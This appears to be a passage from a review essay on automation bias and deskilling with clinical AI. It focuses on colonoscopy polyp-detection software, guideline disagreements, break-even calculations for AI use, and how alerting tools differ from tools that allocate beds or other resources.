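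*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The review points out that real systems make far fewer errors than the 12 in 40 used in the experiment, and that the readers knew no patient would suffer. The experiment shows that even experts will follow wrong advice, but it doesn't measure how often they do so in a clinic.

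In a smaller follow-up, false AI marks swayed inexperienced readers but not very experienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans. Where the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 23.3% of readings, compared with 63.3% without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 63.3% of readings both with and without AI. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

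Experience may give less protection when the AI fails to mark a cancer. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested 10 readers from the English breast-screening service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases without AI, then the same cases six weeks later with a commercial AI product. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed. The readers' median sensitivity on those cancers (the share they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

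Of these experiments, this one most closely resembles an endoscopist relying on CADe when no box appears. Readers also looked at slightly fewer points per second on the missed cancers, 0.44 instead of 0.47. That seems too small a drop to explain the loss of almost half the hits, so the readers probably looked at many of the cancers and decided not to report them.

Taib and colleagues also included 14 mammograms without cancer on which the AI had put a false mark. On these, the readers' false-alarm rate fell from 79% to 61% with AI. Readers using AI therefore called something suspicious less often in both sets of images, as they would with a stricter threshold. If $d'$ had stayed the same and the threshold had moved just enough to lower false alarms to 61%, hits would have fallen from 71% to about 51%. A stricter threshold could therefore account for about 20 points of the 32-point drop in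 hits.

The calculation is rough because it uses medians and takes hits from one set of images and false alarms from another. The software also showed a suspicion score with each mark, and a low score on a false mark might have reassured the readers. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the related concern that radiologists may unknowingly shift their threshold when AI sorts cases into groups with more or less cancer.

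All of these readers were seeing AI output when they made their errors, so the results are evidence of automation bias, not deskilling. They do show how easily a reader's threshold and search can change, which makes a lasting change in either more believable. The effects may also depend on the task. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a 2026 pilot with chest X-rays, concludes that readers' responses to AI marks vary with the kind of image.

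### The argument from disuse

People forget skills they stop practising. Cash, Kelly and colleagues apply this to AI in *Is AI making us stupid?* (2026), building on an argument that one of them, the psychologist Brooke Macnamara, made with other colleagues in 2024. A person who hands part of a task to a machine stops practising that part, even though they still do the task every day. They may not notice the loss, because their results stay good while the machine is running.

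Cash and colleagues read the Polish result as a possible case of such decay. They expect the loss to affect the skill the person has handed over, and think general abilities such as attention and working memory are probably more resistant. If they are right, endoscopists who rely on CADe should get worse at spotting polyps but not at steering the endoscope.

A 2014 study of pilots by Casner and colleagues offers some support. The pilots had learned to fly by hand but had spent most of their careers using a high level of automation. Their instrument scanning and manual control were rusty but largely intact. They did much worse at mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising failed instruments. Spotting a polyp involves both scanning and judgement, so it isn't obvious which finding applies to endoscopists.

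As in the experiments with programmers, the harm seems to depend on how much of the work the AI does. Cash and colleagues describe an experiment where high-school students practised mathematics with an AI that would solve the problems for them. They later did worse on a test without AI than students who had never had it. A third group practised with an AI tutor designed to probe what they knew instead of giving them answers, and did no worse than the students without AI. CADe falls between these two tools.

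Disuse is a poor explanation for the Polish fall, because the doctors still did almost half of their diagnostic colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced. The argument is more persuasive for a department that uses CADe in every examination for years, but none of the colonoscopy studies has tested this.

### Trying less hard

The Polish researchers proposed that continuous exposure to AI could leave clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when making decisions without it, Scientific American reported.

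In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on members of the public. In their first experiment, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems, and some of these people had a chatbot that would give the answer on request. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the chatbot solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone solved 73% and skipped 11%.

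That comparison was flawed because the researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed weak participants from the unaided group but not weak participants who had copied the chatbot's answers. In a second experiment with 667 people, they screened everyone with an unaided test beforehand. The gap in problems solved shrank to six percentage points (71% and 77%), and the difference in skipping (10% and 7%) could easily have been due to chance.

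Even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would explain only half of that six-point gap. The rest may reflect missed practice, since the unaided group had just worked through a set of problems alone. Liu and colleagues also found that people who said they had used the chatbot mainly to get answers did worst, solving 65%. But people who were offered the chatbot and never used it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the unaided group. They were probably keener or more able to begin with, so comparing kinds of user gives only weak evidence of the chatbot's effect.

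Unaided performance suffered after about 10 minutes with the chatbot, too soon for adults to have forgotten fractions. A fall in unaided detection within three months of CADe's arrival therefore need not mean that endoscopists forgot what an adenoma looks like. The comparison is limited because the participants had been told that wrong answers carried no penalty, whereas an endoscopist is responsible for a patient. AI help also doesn't always have this effect. In *Learning with AI Assistance* (Karny, Mayer and colleagues, 2024), suggestions from an AI neither harmed nor improved players' learning in a computer game designed for the study.

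Interviews suggest that experienced endoscopists are unlikely to depend heavily on CADe. In *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) spoke to 13 Canadian endoscopists who had used CADe, none of whom relied on it alone to find polyps. Early-career endoscopists often responded to every alert, while mid-career endoscopists treated CADe as a backup. Most late-career endoscopists stopped using it because the false alarms were too distracting.

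The Polish doctors had decades of experience and so resemble the Canadians who trusted the software least, but they did not choose when to use it. Interviews are also poor at detecting habits people don't know they have, and 13 people are too few to show what is typical of each career stage.

Alerts may also tire doctors. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* analysed 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital by their place in the doctor's daily list. With CADe, ADR was 49.9% in the first three procedures of the day and 39.9% in later ones. Without CADe, it was 39.4% and 40.9%. The steady unaided rate is weak evidence against the idea that longer lists alone caused the fall in Poland, because the interval for the later procedures is wide (32.9% to 49.5%). The drop with CADe suggests that tired doctors stop responding to the alerts, which would reduce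 detection while the AI is running but would not be a loss of unaided skill.

### Measurements that would separate the causes

Withdrawal time is the easiest measure to collect. If doctors withdrew faster on AI-free days after CADe arrived than they had before, poorer exposure or lower effort would be the likely cause of weaker detection. An unchanged time wouldn't rule out poor exposure, because a doctor can spend eight minutes looking down the middle of the bowel, but video can help identify it. *See more, detect more* (2026) used machine learning to study inspection technique, and distinguished clear views down the bowel from views of the side walls and from the obscured views that occur when working around folds and bends.

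Researchers can also measure gaze during real examinations. *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection* recorded where endoscopists were looking every 30 milliseconds during withdrawal, excluding time spent examining and treating polyps. Recording gaze this way on AI-free days, before and after a hospital introduced CADe, would directly test whether endoscopists' visual search had narrowed.

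Reviewers could use video to determine whether a missed polyp never came into view, appeared on screen without the doctor looking at it, or was looked at and passed over. They would first need to know which polyps the doctor had missed. A second colonoscopy would reveal many of them but is a burden on patients. Running CADe on the recordings afterwards is easier, but it would not reveal polyps that both the doctor and the software missed.

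None of these measurements cleanly separates poorer recognition from a stricter threshold. To separate them, researchers need to show the same doctors a standard set of clips, some with polyps and some without, before and after the doctors work with CADe. Everyone sees the same polyps, so differences between patients can't affect the result. The clips without polyps give the false-alarm rate needed to calculate $d'$.

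The tests would need many clips, and harder ones than Troya and colleagues used. With 100 polyp-free clips in each test, a drop in one doctor's false-alarm rate from 10% to 5.5% is a change of 4.5 points, barely larger than its standard error of 3.8 points. With 20 doctors, the standard error of the average change falls to about 0.8 points if all the readings are independent, so a 4.5-point change would be clear.

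Doctors may try harder in a test than on an ordinary afternoon, so clips are a poor measure of effort. This limitation is useful when researchers compare clip scores with clinical results. If a doctor's adenoma detection rate (ADR) has fallen but their score on difficult clips hasn't changed, they can probably still recognise polyps, and the fall is more likely to be due to exposure or effort.

A break from AI can also help distinguish a changed habit from a weaker ability to recognize lesions, because the habit should recover faster. Researchers would have to measure the speed of recovery, since working unaided during the break also retrains the doctor, so one who had fully recovered after six months could have had either problem.

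## Does lost skill matter if the AI is always available?

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, thinks the big question about deskilling will be whether it matters. He said this to Rosenbluth in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, a newspaper article on the Polish study. Doctors have often lost a skill once a tool replaced it, without harm to patients. Doctors in the eighteenth century examined the heart and lungs without a stethoscope, which many doctors today would struggle to do.

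The same could be true of spotting polyps. A patient benefits when someone finds and removes an adenoma, whether the doctor or the software noticed it first. If doctors find more adenomas with CADe than they did alone, their patients are better off even if the doctors' unaided skill declines. And if the software finds an adenoma in eight extra patients per 100, a doctor who switches it off to stay in practice misses those eight adenomas. People have accepted similar losses of skill elsewhere. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, mentions that satellite navigation has eroded people's ability to find their way, yet few drivers have gone back to paper maps.

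Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist at University College Hospital in London, wrote the comment published with the Polish study. He thinks AI, unlike older tools, needs long-term human supervision. A stethoscope works much the same from one year to the next, but developers train an algorithm on data from a particular time, and its performance can change as conditions change. He told Rosenbluth that even new ceiling lights can make an AI's results completely wrong, and he asks how he will spot the errors if he loses his skills.

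This argument is most convincing when a polyp is in full view and the software doesn't mark it. A doctor with good unaided skill removes the polyp anyway, while a doctor who depends on the software may miss it. But even a skilled doctor would be slow to notice a gradual decline in the software. If it went from missing 5 visible polyps in 100 to missing 10, she would see only one extra miss in every 20 polyps. A hospital could find the problem sooner by regularly testing the software on recent recordings in which experts had marked the polyps. That requires some experts who can still find polyps unaided, though not necessarily every endoscopist. But until the hospital found the fault, each patient would depend on their own doctor's skill.

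### How much does CADe add?

In the pooled analysis of 44 trials, CADe raised ADR from 36.7% to 44.7%, but its effect on more dangerous growths was much smaller. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) position statement, *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance* (Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), reports that doctors found an advanced adenoma or advanced serrated lesion in 12.7% of patients with CADe and 11.5% without it, a relative increase of 16% (95% interval 2% to 32%). The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed, at 0.13 with CADe and 0.12 without it.

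Analysing each product separately gives less reason for confidence. Downes, Dadswell and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*, found a higher ADR with all eight systems they reviewed, although the increase was not statistically significant for two. Only four had data on advanced adenomas, and none of those showed a statistically significant gain in detecting them. None of the studies had data on later cancers or deaths.

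A Danish trial shows that a large rise in ADR can come almost entirely from tiny growths. In *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues, 2025), four centres alternated between two weeks with GI Genius and two weeks without it. ADR was 59.1% with the software and 46.6% without. The doctors found 101 more adenomas in the AI group, which was almost the same size as the control group. Of these, 90 were 5 mm or smaller, nine were between 6 and 9 mm, and two were 10 mm or larger. Differences between the patients may also explain some of the gain, because 22% of the AI group were under surveillance after earlier polyp removal, compared with 14% of the control group.

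Results from routine practice are often weaker. From November 2021, staff at a hospital in Wenzhou, China, switched on CADe in every room at the start of each working day. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12,214 colonoscopies from this period with 5,390 from before the hospital had the software. ADR rose from 27.3% to 29.5%, while detection of advanced adenomas stayed about the same (5.7% and 5.6%).

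This hospital comes close to the case where AI is always available. The earlier colonoscopies took place before the doctors began using CADe there, so the gain of 2.2 points is what remained after any harm from changed habits or lost skill that showed while the software was on. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for differences such as the patients' age and the reason for the examination, but because this is a before-and-after comparison, other changes at the hospital could have affected the result.

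Two randomised trials found even smaller differences. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* reports an ADR of 38.4% with CADe and 37.7% without, in 497 patients at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada. In Sweden, Schöler, Alavanja and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice*, found 43% with CADe and 41% without among 240 patients. Neither trial was large enough to contradict the pooled result. The interval for the difference in the first trial runs from a fall of about eight points to a rise of about nine, and Schöler and colleagues designed theirs to detect a difference of 17 points.

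CADe may also add little where doctors already find many adenomas. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a Taiwanese trial of 1,356 people in which detection with the software was no worse than without it. Detection was significantly better only among people with a positive stool test, and the extra adenomas found in that group were mostly tiny.

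The choice of product may matter too. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, an analysis of 48 trials, reports relative increases in ADR of 26% for ENDO-AID, 18% for CAD EYE and 15% for GI Genius. For doctors with an unaided ADR of 36.7%, those increases would be about 9.5, 6.6 and 5.5 percentage points. The intervals overlap, so the ranking is uncertain.

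Barkun and colleagues suggest that the gap between trials and routine practice comes partly from how doctors use the software. Trial protocols keep doctors engaged with it, but in routine practice they can ignore the boxes or turn it off. They do so partly because of false alarms. Some studies have counted 26 or 27 per colonoscopy, most of them very brief.

### What the guidelines concluded

In March 2025, three expert panels published guidance on CADe based on the same evidence, including the same computer model, but reached three different conclusions. They were a panel convened by the *BMJ* (*Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy*, 2025) and panels from the American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) and ESGE. *Same evidence but different recommendations*, a short commentary, compares them.

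| Guideline | Who was on the panel | Conclusion on CADe |
|---|---|---|
| *BMJ* | Clinicians, methodologists and patients | Weak recommendation against |
| AGA | Clinicians and methodologists | No recommendation |
| ESGE | Clinicians | Weak recommendation for, in screening and surveillance only |

The model simulated 100,000 people aged 60 to 69 over ten years. With CADe, 71 in every 10,000 developed colorectal cancer and 13 died of it, compared with 82 and 15 without it. (The ESGE statement swaps the two death figures in its text but gives them correctly in its table.) But more people needed repeat colonoscopies because doctors had found a polyp. The totals in the commentary imply about 57 additional colonoscopies for each cancer prevented.

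Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what patients value. Thirteen of the 19 ESGE panel members who voted thought most well-informed patients would choose CADe for the chance of avoiding cancer. The other six thought the benefit too small to justify the extra surveillance and the removal of growths that would never have caused harm. The AGA panel considered the evidence on cancer and deaths too uncertain to recommend for or against CADe, according to AGA's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy*. Patient Care Online (2025) reported that Shahnaz Sultan, who helped write that guideline, called the current software "version 1.0" because it finds lesions that are easy to detect.

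The modelled benefit is probably somewhat too high. It relies on the link between doctors' ADRs and their patients' later cancers, but CADe mainly finds additional small adenomas. An eight-point rise in ADR from software may therefore prevent fewer cancers than the same rise from better technique.

None of the three panels could consider the Polish result, because it appeared five months later. The ESGE panel also did not include doctors' unaided performance among its outcomes. It therefore compared the options as if introducing CADe did not harm patients whose doctors work without it.

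Later guidance has also been cautious. In March 2026, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on treatments and technology, published *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps*. The guidance allows hospitals to use six CADe products for four years while the companies collect more evidence. NICE asks for data on adenoma detection by polyp type and size, cancers after colonoscopy, and clinical management, but not on unaided detection.

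In the United States, the American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ASGE, 2026) invited comments on draft guidance until 5 July 2026. The final version does not appear to be out yet. AGA planned to update its guideline within one to two years, and in the meantime says clinicians should not feel obliged to use CADe.

### When would doctors still need the skill?

The split between the guidelines means that doctors can't count on having CADe wherever they work. Although Wachter questions whether deskilling matters, he told Rosenbluth that it could endanger patients during this transition, because a doctor used to AI may move to an employer that doesn't have it. He also doubted that doctors would notice their own decline. A hospital could also lose the software, because NICE may revise or withdraw its guidance if the companies don't produce the evidence. NICE will review the guidance after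 four years in any case.

Lenharo describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher in Helsinki, of accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

Some patients will have colonoscopies without CADe even in hospitals that own it. For people with inflammatory bowel disease or Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that greatly raises the risk of bowel cancer, NICE limits CADe to research. Many trials excluded these patients, whose bowels may look different or contain different kinds of polyp. Downes and colleagues cite one retrospective study in inflammatory bowel disease in which the ADR was 38% lower with GI Genius, although they think the study's design may explain the result. An English endoscopist who follows the guidance will therefore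 use CADe for most patients and work unaided on some of those at highest risk.

ESGE makes no recommendation for people with symptoms either. A department that used CADe only where ESGE recommends it would leave it off for most diagnostic colonoscopies, the kind in which the Polish doctors' detection fell.

Software breakdowns are a weaker reason to worry. If it is down for one procedure in 100, a six-point drop in unaided detection lowers the overall ADR by 0.06 points, or six patients in 10,000. A long outage would be more serious for the patients booked during it, but a hospital could postpone some of the less urgent examinations.

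Doctors also need their own skill to find lesions that the software handles badly. Serrated lesions are the usual example, but the evidence on them has become more mixed. Schöler and colleagues reported them in 22% of patients examined with CADe and 11% of those examined without it. Doctors in the AI group also used a colour-enhancing view far more often (45% of examinations against 11%), which may have helped. In the everyday-practice trial in Europe and Canada, doctors also found more serrated lesions with CADe (0.30 per colonoscopy, compared with 0.19 without it). Downes and colleagues found no statistically significant gain for any system, and NICE considers the evidence insufficient.

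Doctors need two further skills while the software is running. The first is judging whether each alert marks a polyp. In the pooled trials, doctors found harmless polyps in 34.0% of patients with CADe and 28.8% without it. Doctors who use CADe often practise judging alerts, so this skill should decline less than the ability to search unaided. The second skill is exposing the bowel wall. If that declined, doctors would find fewer polyps even in a hospital that never turns the software off.

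### How often must the AI be on?

A simple calculation shows when CADe would raise detection across a whole department despite some loss of unaided skill. Let $g$ be the gain in ADR when the AI is on and $l$ the loss when it is off, both in percentage points and both measured against the doctors' ADR before they had any AI. If the AI is on in a share $p$ of procedures, the overall change in ADR is

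$$pg - (1-p)l,$$

which is positive when

$$p > \frac{l}{g+l}.$$

With the pooled gain of 8.0 points and the Polish loss of 6.0, the break-even share is 6.0/14.0, or about 43%.

Suppose a department does 1,000 colonoscopies a year and its doctors had an ADR of 30% before CADe, so they found adenomas in 300 patients. Their ADR is now 38% with the AI on and 24% with it off. If they use it in 400 procedures, they find adenomas in 152 of those patients and 144 of the other 600, a total of 296. The total is 310 if they use it in 500 procedures and 366 if they use it in 900.

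The table gives the break-even share for other gains and losses. A one-point loss is about as large as the fall among experienced doctors in Norway, although that study counted only polyps of 5 mm or more.

| Gain with AI on | Loss of 6 points | Loss of 3 points | Loss of 1 point | No loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 points (44 pooled trials) | 43% | 27% | 11% | Any use helps |
| 5.5 points (estimate for GI Genius) | 52% | 35% | 15% | Any use helps |
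| 2.2 points (Wenzhou) | 73% | 58% | 31% | Any use helps |
| 0.7 points (everyday-practice trial) | 90% | 81% | 59% | Any use helps |

If CADe adds nothing in a particular hospital, no amount of use can make up for even a small loss.

The 43% figure also assumes that the pooled gain is measured against doctors' detection before they used AI. If the trials compared CADe with doctors whose unaided detection had already fallen by six points, the true gain would be two points, and the AI would have to be on in 75% of procedures to break even.

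The Polish data show why these numbers should be combined cautiously. After the software arrived, the doctors used it in 53% of diagnostic colonoscopies. A gain of eight points with the AI and a loss of six without it should have raised their overall ADR by about 1.4 points. Instead it fell by more than four points, because detection was below its earlier level even when the AI was on. On those figures, ADR would still have fallen if the doctors had used the AI every time. If a change in the patients caused part of the fall, the true gain would be larger and the true loss smaller.

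Some patients can also be worse off even if the overall detection rate rises. In the department that uses CADe in 900 procedures, doctors find adenomas in 24 of the 100 patients they examine unaided, where they would once have found them in 30. If the department uses CADe only for the patients covered by the NICE guidance, many of those 100 will have inflammatory bowel disease or Lynch syndrome. The loss of skill makes doctors more likely to miss these patients' adenomas, and the patients get no benefit from the software.

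The calculation treats every patient with a detected adenoma alike, but patients care about cancer. In the model behind the 2025 guidelines, an eight-point rise in ADR prevented about 11 cancers per 10,000 people over ten years. At the same rate, a six-point loss would cause about eight extra cancers per 10,000 people examined unaided. Both numbers would be lower if the adenomas gained and lost were mostly tiny. The break-even share would also change if, for example, CADe added only small adenomas while unaided doctors began to miss some large ones. The Polish study found too few advanced adenomas to show whether that happened.

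## How does a tool that alerts differ from one that allocates resources?

Losing clinical skill has different consequences with an alerting tool than with one that allocates resources. When CADe misses a polyp in full view, a skilled doctor can still find it. But if a ranking program places a patient too low to get a bed or an organ, a doctor's skill helps only if someone has the authority to change the ranking.

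### Four stages of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, a monitor might detect an abnormal heart rhythm, one program might combine it with other signs to make a diagnosis, another might recommend a drug, and an automatic pump might deliver it.

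A machine can also do more or less of the work at each stage. When choosing an action, it might give a person several options, carry one out unless the person objects, or act without human input.

The table places four typical tools on these stages. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care.

| Tool | Gathering information | Analysing it | Choosing an action | Carrying it out |
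|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADe | Doctor steers the camera, software scans each frame | Software marks possible polyps, doctor judges them | Doctor | Doctor |
| Sepsis alert | Software collects vital signs and test results | Software estimates the risk | Doctor or nurse | Staff |
| Triage ranking | Software reads the patients' records | Software scores their urgency | Software sets the order, staff may change it | Staff |
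| Automatic service cut-off | Software reads the person's records | Software checks them against the rules | Software | Software ends the service |

CADe and the sepsis alert leave a person to choose what to do. The triage ranking suggests a choice, and the automatic cut-off takes effect without anyone's agreement.

The stages don't indicate whether a tool allocates a scarce resource. An automatic drug pump carries out an action, but it doesn't take a resource away from other patients. A simple risk score only analyses information, but it becomes a resource-allocating tool if a hospital uses it to decide who gets the last intensive-care bed.

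### What changes when one patient's gain is another's loss

Ferzana (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, separates predicting what will happen to patients from allocating resources among them. The paper describes allocation as choosing who gets what in order to maximise

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \pi_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}[u_{ij}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i} \pi_{ij} \le C_j,$$

where $\pi_{ij}$ is 1 if patient $i$ gets resource $j$ and 0 otherwise, $\mathbb{E}[u_{ij}]$ is the expected health benefit to that patient, and $C_j$ is the amount of the resource available. The limit $C_j$ makes patients compete. CADe has no comparable limit, since a box around one patient's polyp uses up nothing that another patient needs.

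The two kinds of tool also differ in who can correct a mistake and who is likely to notice it.

| | Alerting tool | Resource-allocating tool |
|---|---|---|
| Who can catch an error | The clinician treating the patient | Someone with authority to change the allocation |
| Effect on other patients | Small while staff have time to respond | One patient's gain is another's loss |
| Who sees the error | The clinician sees false alarms, but misses can stay hidden for years | The person who goes without may see the harm but not its cause |
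| Can it be undone? | Usually, if someone notices in time | A bed can go to someone else, a transplanted organ can't |
| Values built in | How many false alarms are worth one extra detection | Who should come first |
| Skill at risk | Detecting | Prioritising and overriding |

Whether a mistake can be undone depends more on the resource than on the software. A hospital can move a patient into a monitored bed an hour late, but that may not undo the harm done while the patient was unmonitored. An agency can restore a payment, but the person may already have gone weeks without care. Alerts can also lead to permanent harm, for example when a doctor removes a harmless growth and the patient bleeds.

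Both kinds of tool have built-in values. The developers of CADe choose a cut-off that balances missed polyps against false alarms. The same patient bears most of the harms and benefits of that choice, and the doctor can ignore a box that looks wrong. With a resource-allocating tool, one person gets the benefit and another bears the harm.

Suppose one monitored bed is free and two patients could use it. Patient A has a 50% risk of deteriorating, which the bed would lower to 40%. Patient B has a 20% risk, which the bed would lower to 5%. A program that ranks patients by risk gives the bed to A. A program that ranks them by how much the bed would lower their risk gives it to B, whose risk falls by 15 points instead of 10. If deteriorating would harm A twice as much as B, a program that ranks them by how much harm the bed would prevent gives it to A. All three rankings use the same correct predictions,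 so better prediction can't show which ranking is right.

Ferzana compared ranking by risk with ranking by benefit in a simulated emergency department, where 500 simulated patients competed for 30 monitored beds and 50 scanning slots. Ranking by benefit produced 18–25% more total benefit, even though the predictions were equally accurate. This is partly because the simulation scored both methods on much the same measure of benefit that ranking by benefit was designed to maximise. Ferzana presents the simulation as a demonstration of the idea, not a realistic clinical test.

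The score in the simulation depends on the weight given to each patient's severity and the penalty for leaving severe cases without help. Changing either could change who gets a bed. Ferzana adds that maximising total benefit may conflict with a fair distribution between groups of patients.

The two kinds of tool also put different skills at risk. An intensive-care doctor interviewed for *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* thought that physical examination skills had already declined from one generation of doctors to the next, and others feared that relying on AI would erode clinical skills further. Staff need these detection skills when an alert fails to sound.

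For tools that allocate resources, the relevant loss is closer to what *Deskilling dilemma* calls "moral deskilling", a decline in ethical sensitivity and judgement. This could leave clinicians less able to notice when an AI's suggestion conflicts with a patient's interests. A doctor might recognise every sick patient on a ward but be out of practice at deciding which of them should get the only free bed. However, both papers describe concerns rather than measured losses.

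### One model used in two ways

Suppose a hospital has 100 patients, and 10 of them will deteriorate in the next day. A model flags 20 patients, including seven of those 10. The other 13 flagged patients will not deteriorate in that time.

The hospital first uses the model as an alert. Staff check every flagged patient and recognise all seven who are getting worse. They also watch the 80 patients without a flag, three of whom will deteriorate. If staff can recognise 60% of deteriorating patients unaided, and they are no worse with the kind of patient the model misses, they find 1.8 of the three on average and miss 1.2. In general, the number missed is

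$$10(1-s)(1-h),$$

where $s$ is the share of deteriorating patients that the model flags and $h$ is the share that staff recognise unaided. If staff skill falls from 60% to 40%, the number missed rises from 1.2 to 1.8.

The hospital then uses the same model as a binding rule for assigning its 20 monitored beds. All 20 flagged patients get a bed, although 13 of them don't need one, and three unflagged patients who need a bed go without.

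| Staff's unaided detection | Missed with no tool | Missed with the tool as an alert | Without a bed under the binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.0 | 1.2 | 3 |
| 40% | 6.0 | 1.8 | 3 |

Deskilling weakens the staff judgement that protects patients when the alerting tool misses them. It makes no difference under the binding rule, because staff judgement plays no part in filling the beds. Even staff who recognised every deteriorating patient could not get a bed for the three the model missed.

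Alerts still help the less skilled staff. With the alert, they miss 1.8 patients, fewer than the 4.0 that more skilled staff miss without it. But if the alert stops working, the less skilled staff miss 6.0.

The 1.2 figure assumes that staff and the model make mistakes independently. If the three patients have subtle symptoms that staff also overlook, the alert could leave as many patients without help as the binding rule. If staff are particularly good at spotting this kind of patient, they might find all three. Automation bias makes the worse outcome more likely, because staff may look less carefully at patients the model hasn't flagged.

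Staff may also ignore some alerts. Suppose they ignore one in five and treat those patients as though no alert had sounded. They then miss about 1.8 patients if they catch 60% of cases unaided, and 2.6 if they catch 40%. Unaided skill therefore protects flagged patients as well as those the model misses.

If staff could override the bed rule, they could use their skill again. With 60% skill, they would recognise an average of 1.8 of the three patients without a bed. But all 20 beds are full, so they would have to move someone out each time they moved a patient in. If they always chose someone who didn't need monitoring, an average of 1.2 patients who needed it would go without, the same as with the alert. If they chose at random, seven in every 20 moves would take a bed from someone who needed it, and about 1.8 patients would go without.

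To override the tool well, staff therefore need to judge both who is getting worse and who can safely give up a bed. A nurse may know her own patient well but know nothing about the 20 people in monitored beds on another ward.

The mistakes are also hard to see from those beds. The 13 patients who didn't need monitoring stay well, which can look like proof that monitoring worked. The three who needed it but didn't get it are among 80 patients elsewhere in the hospital, where staff will see them deteriorate but may not know that the model had ranked them too low.

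### How people cope when automation fails

Experiments outside medicine suggest that people cope worse with a machine's breakdown if it had been choosing actions for them. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation in fields such as aviation and industrial process control. A higher degree meant the machine did more of the work within a stage or took on a later stage.

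For each experiment, they calculated a rank correlation between the degree of automation and how well people performed. A correlation of 1 means that performance consistently improved as automation increased, and −1 means that it consistently got worse. Across 16 experiments, the average correlation for routine performance was 0.51. Across nine experiments, it was −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand.

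Wickens calls this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. People's awareness of what was happening also tended to decline as automation increased (−0.29).

The trade-off was much stronger in six experiments that compared automation of analysis with automation that also helped choose the action. The average correlation in these experiments was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. A sepsis alert differs from a triage ranking in the same way, since the alert reports a risk and the ranking proposes whom to see first.

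The −0.90 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The correlations published for each experiment imply that only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, and two of the meta-analysis's authors had worked on both. The researchers also ranked conditions by whether their differences were statistically significant, so the correlations don't show how much worse people did. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students.

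Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the same predictions with crews of licensed nuclear operators, who followed realistic procedures in a full power plant simulator. The crews' measured awareness rose with the degree of automation, and the expected effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning had also argued, in reply to another automation researcher, that the field should move from artificial tasks to the problems that designers of real workplaces face.

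Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the nuclear study had tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant failed, but the automation that guided crews through a procedure kept working, so it could have helped them deal with the valve.

They also objected to the measure of awareness because it asked operators which readings were important instead of what the readings were. The study didn't measure routine performance, and with only eight crews it could have missed a real difference. Each crew also faced a valve fault in four scenarios, so the later faults were probably less surprising. The operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect, since they reported more difficulty staying involved as automation increased.

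These objections weaken the nuclear study as evidence against the effect, but they don't show that the effect occurs among experts doing realistic work. Wickens and colleagues themselves consider that question open. The laboratory experiments tested the relevant failure, but mostly on beginners, and the nuclear study tested experts on a different failure.

Neither closely matches the bed rule, whose most worrying failure is a wrong ranking that looks normal, so staff would have no breakdown to respond to. The meta-analysis did count following wrong advice as a sign of lost awareness, but it combined this with other signs, and the average correlation was modest. It also measured how people coped when automation failed during an experiment, not whether they lost a skill over years of disuse.

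### When an alert becomes an allocation

Alerts allocate staff attention, which can be as scarce as beds. Synapse (2026), a newspaper at the University of California, San Francisco, points out that the threshold for an alert determines which patients get extra attention. Each alert also takes staff time. *When AI Becomes Extra Work* (2026) reports that clinicians often have to check the underlying data, acknowledge the alert and record whether they agree with it.

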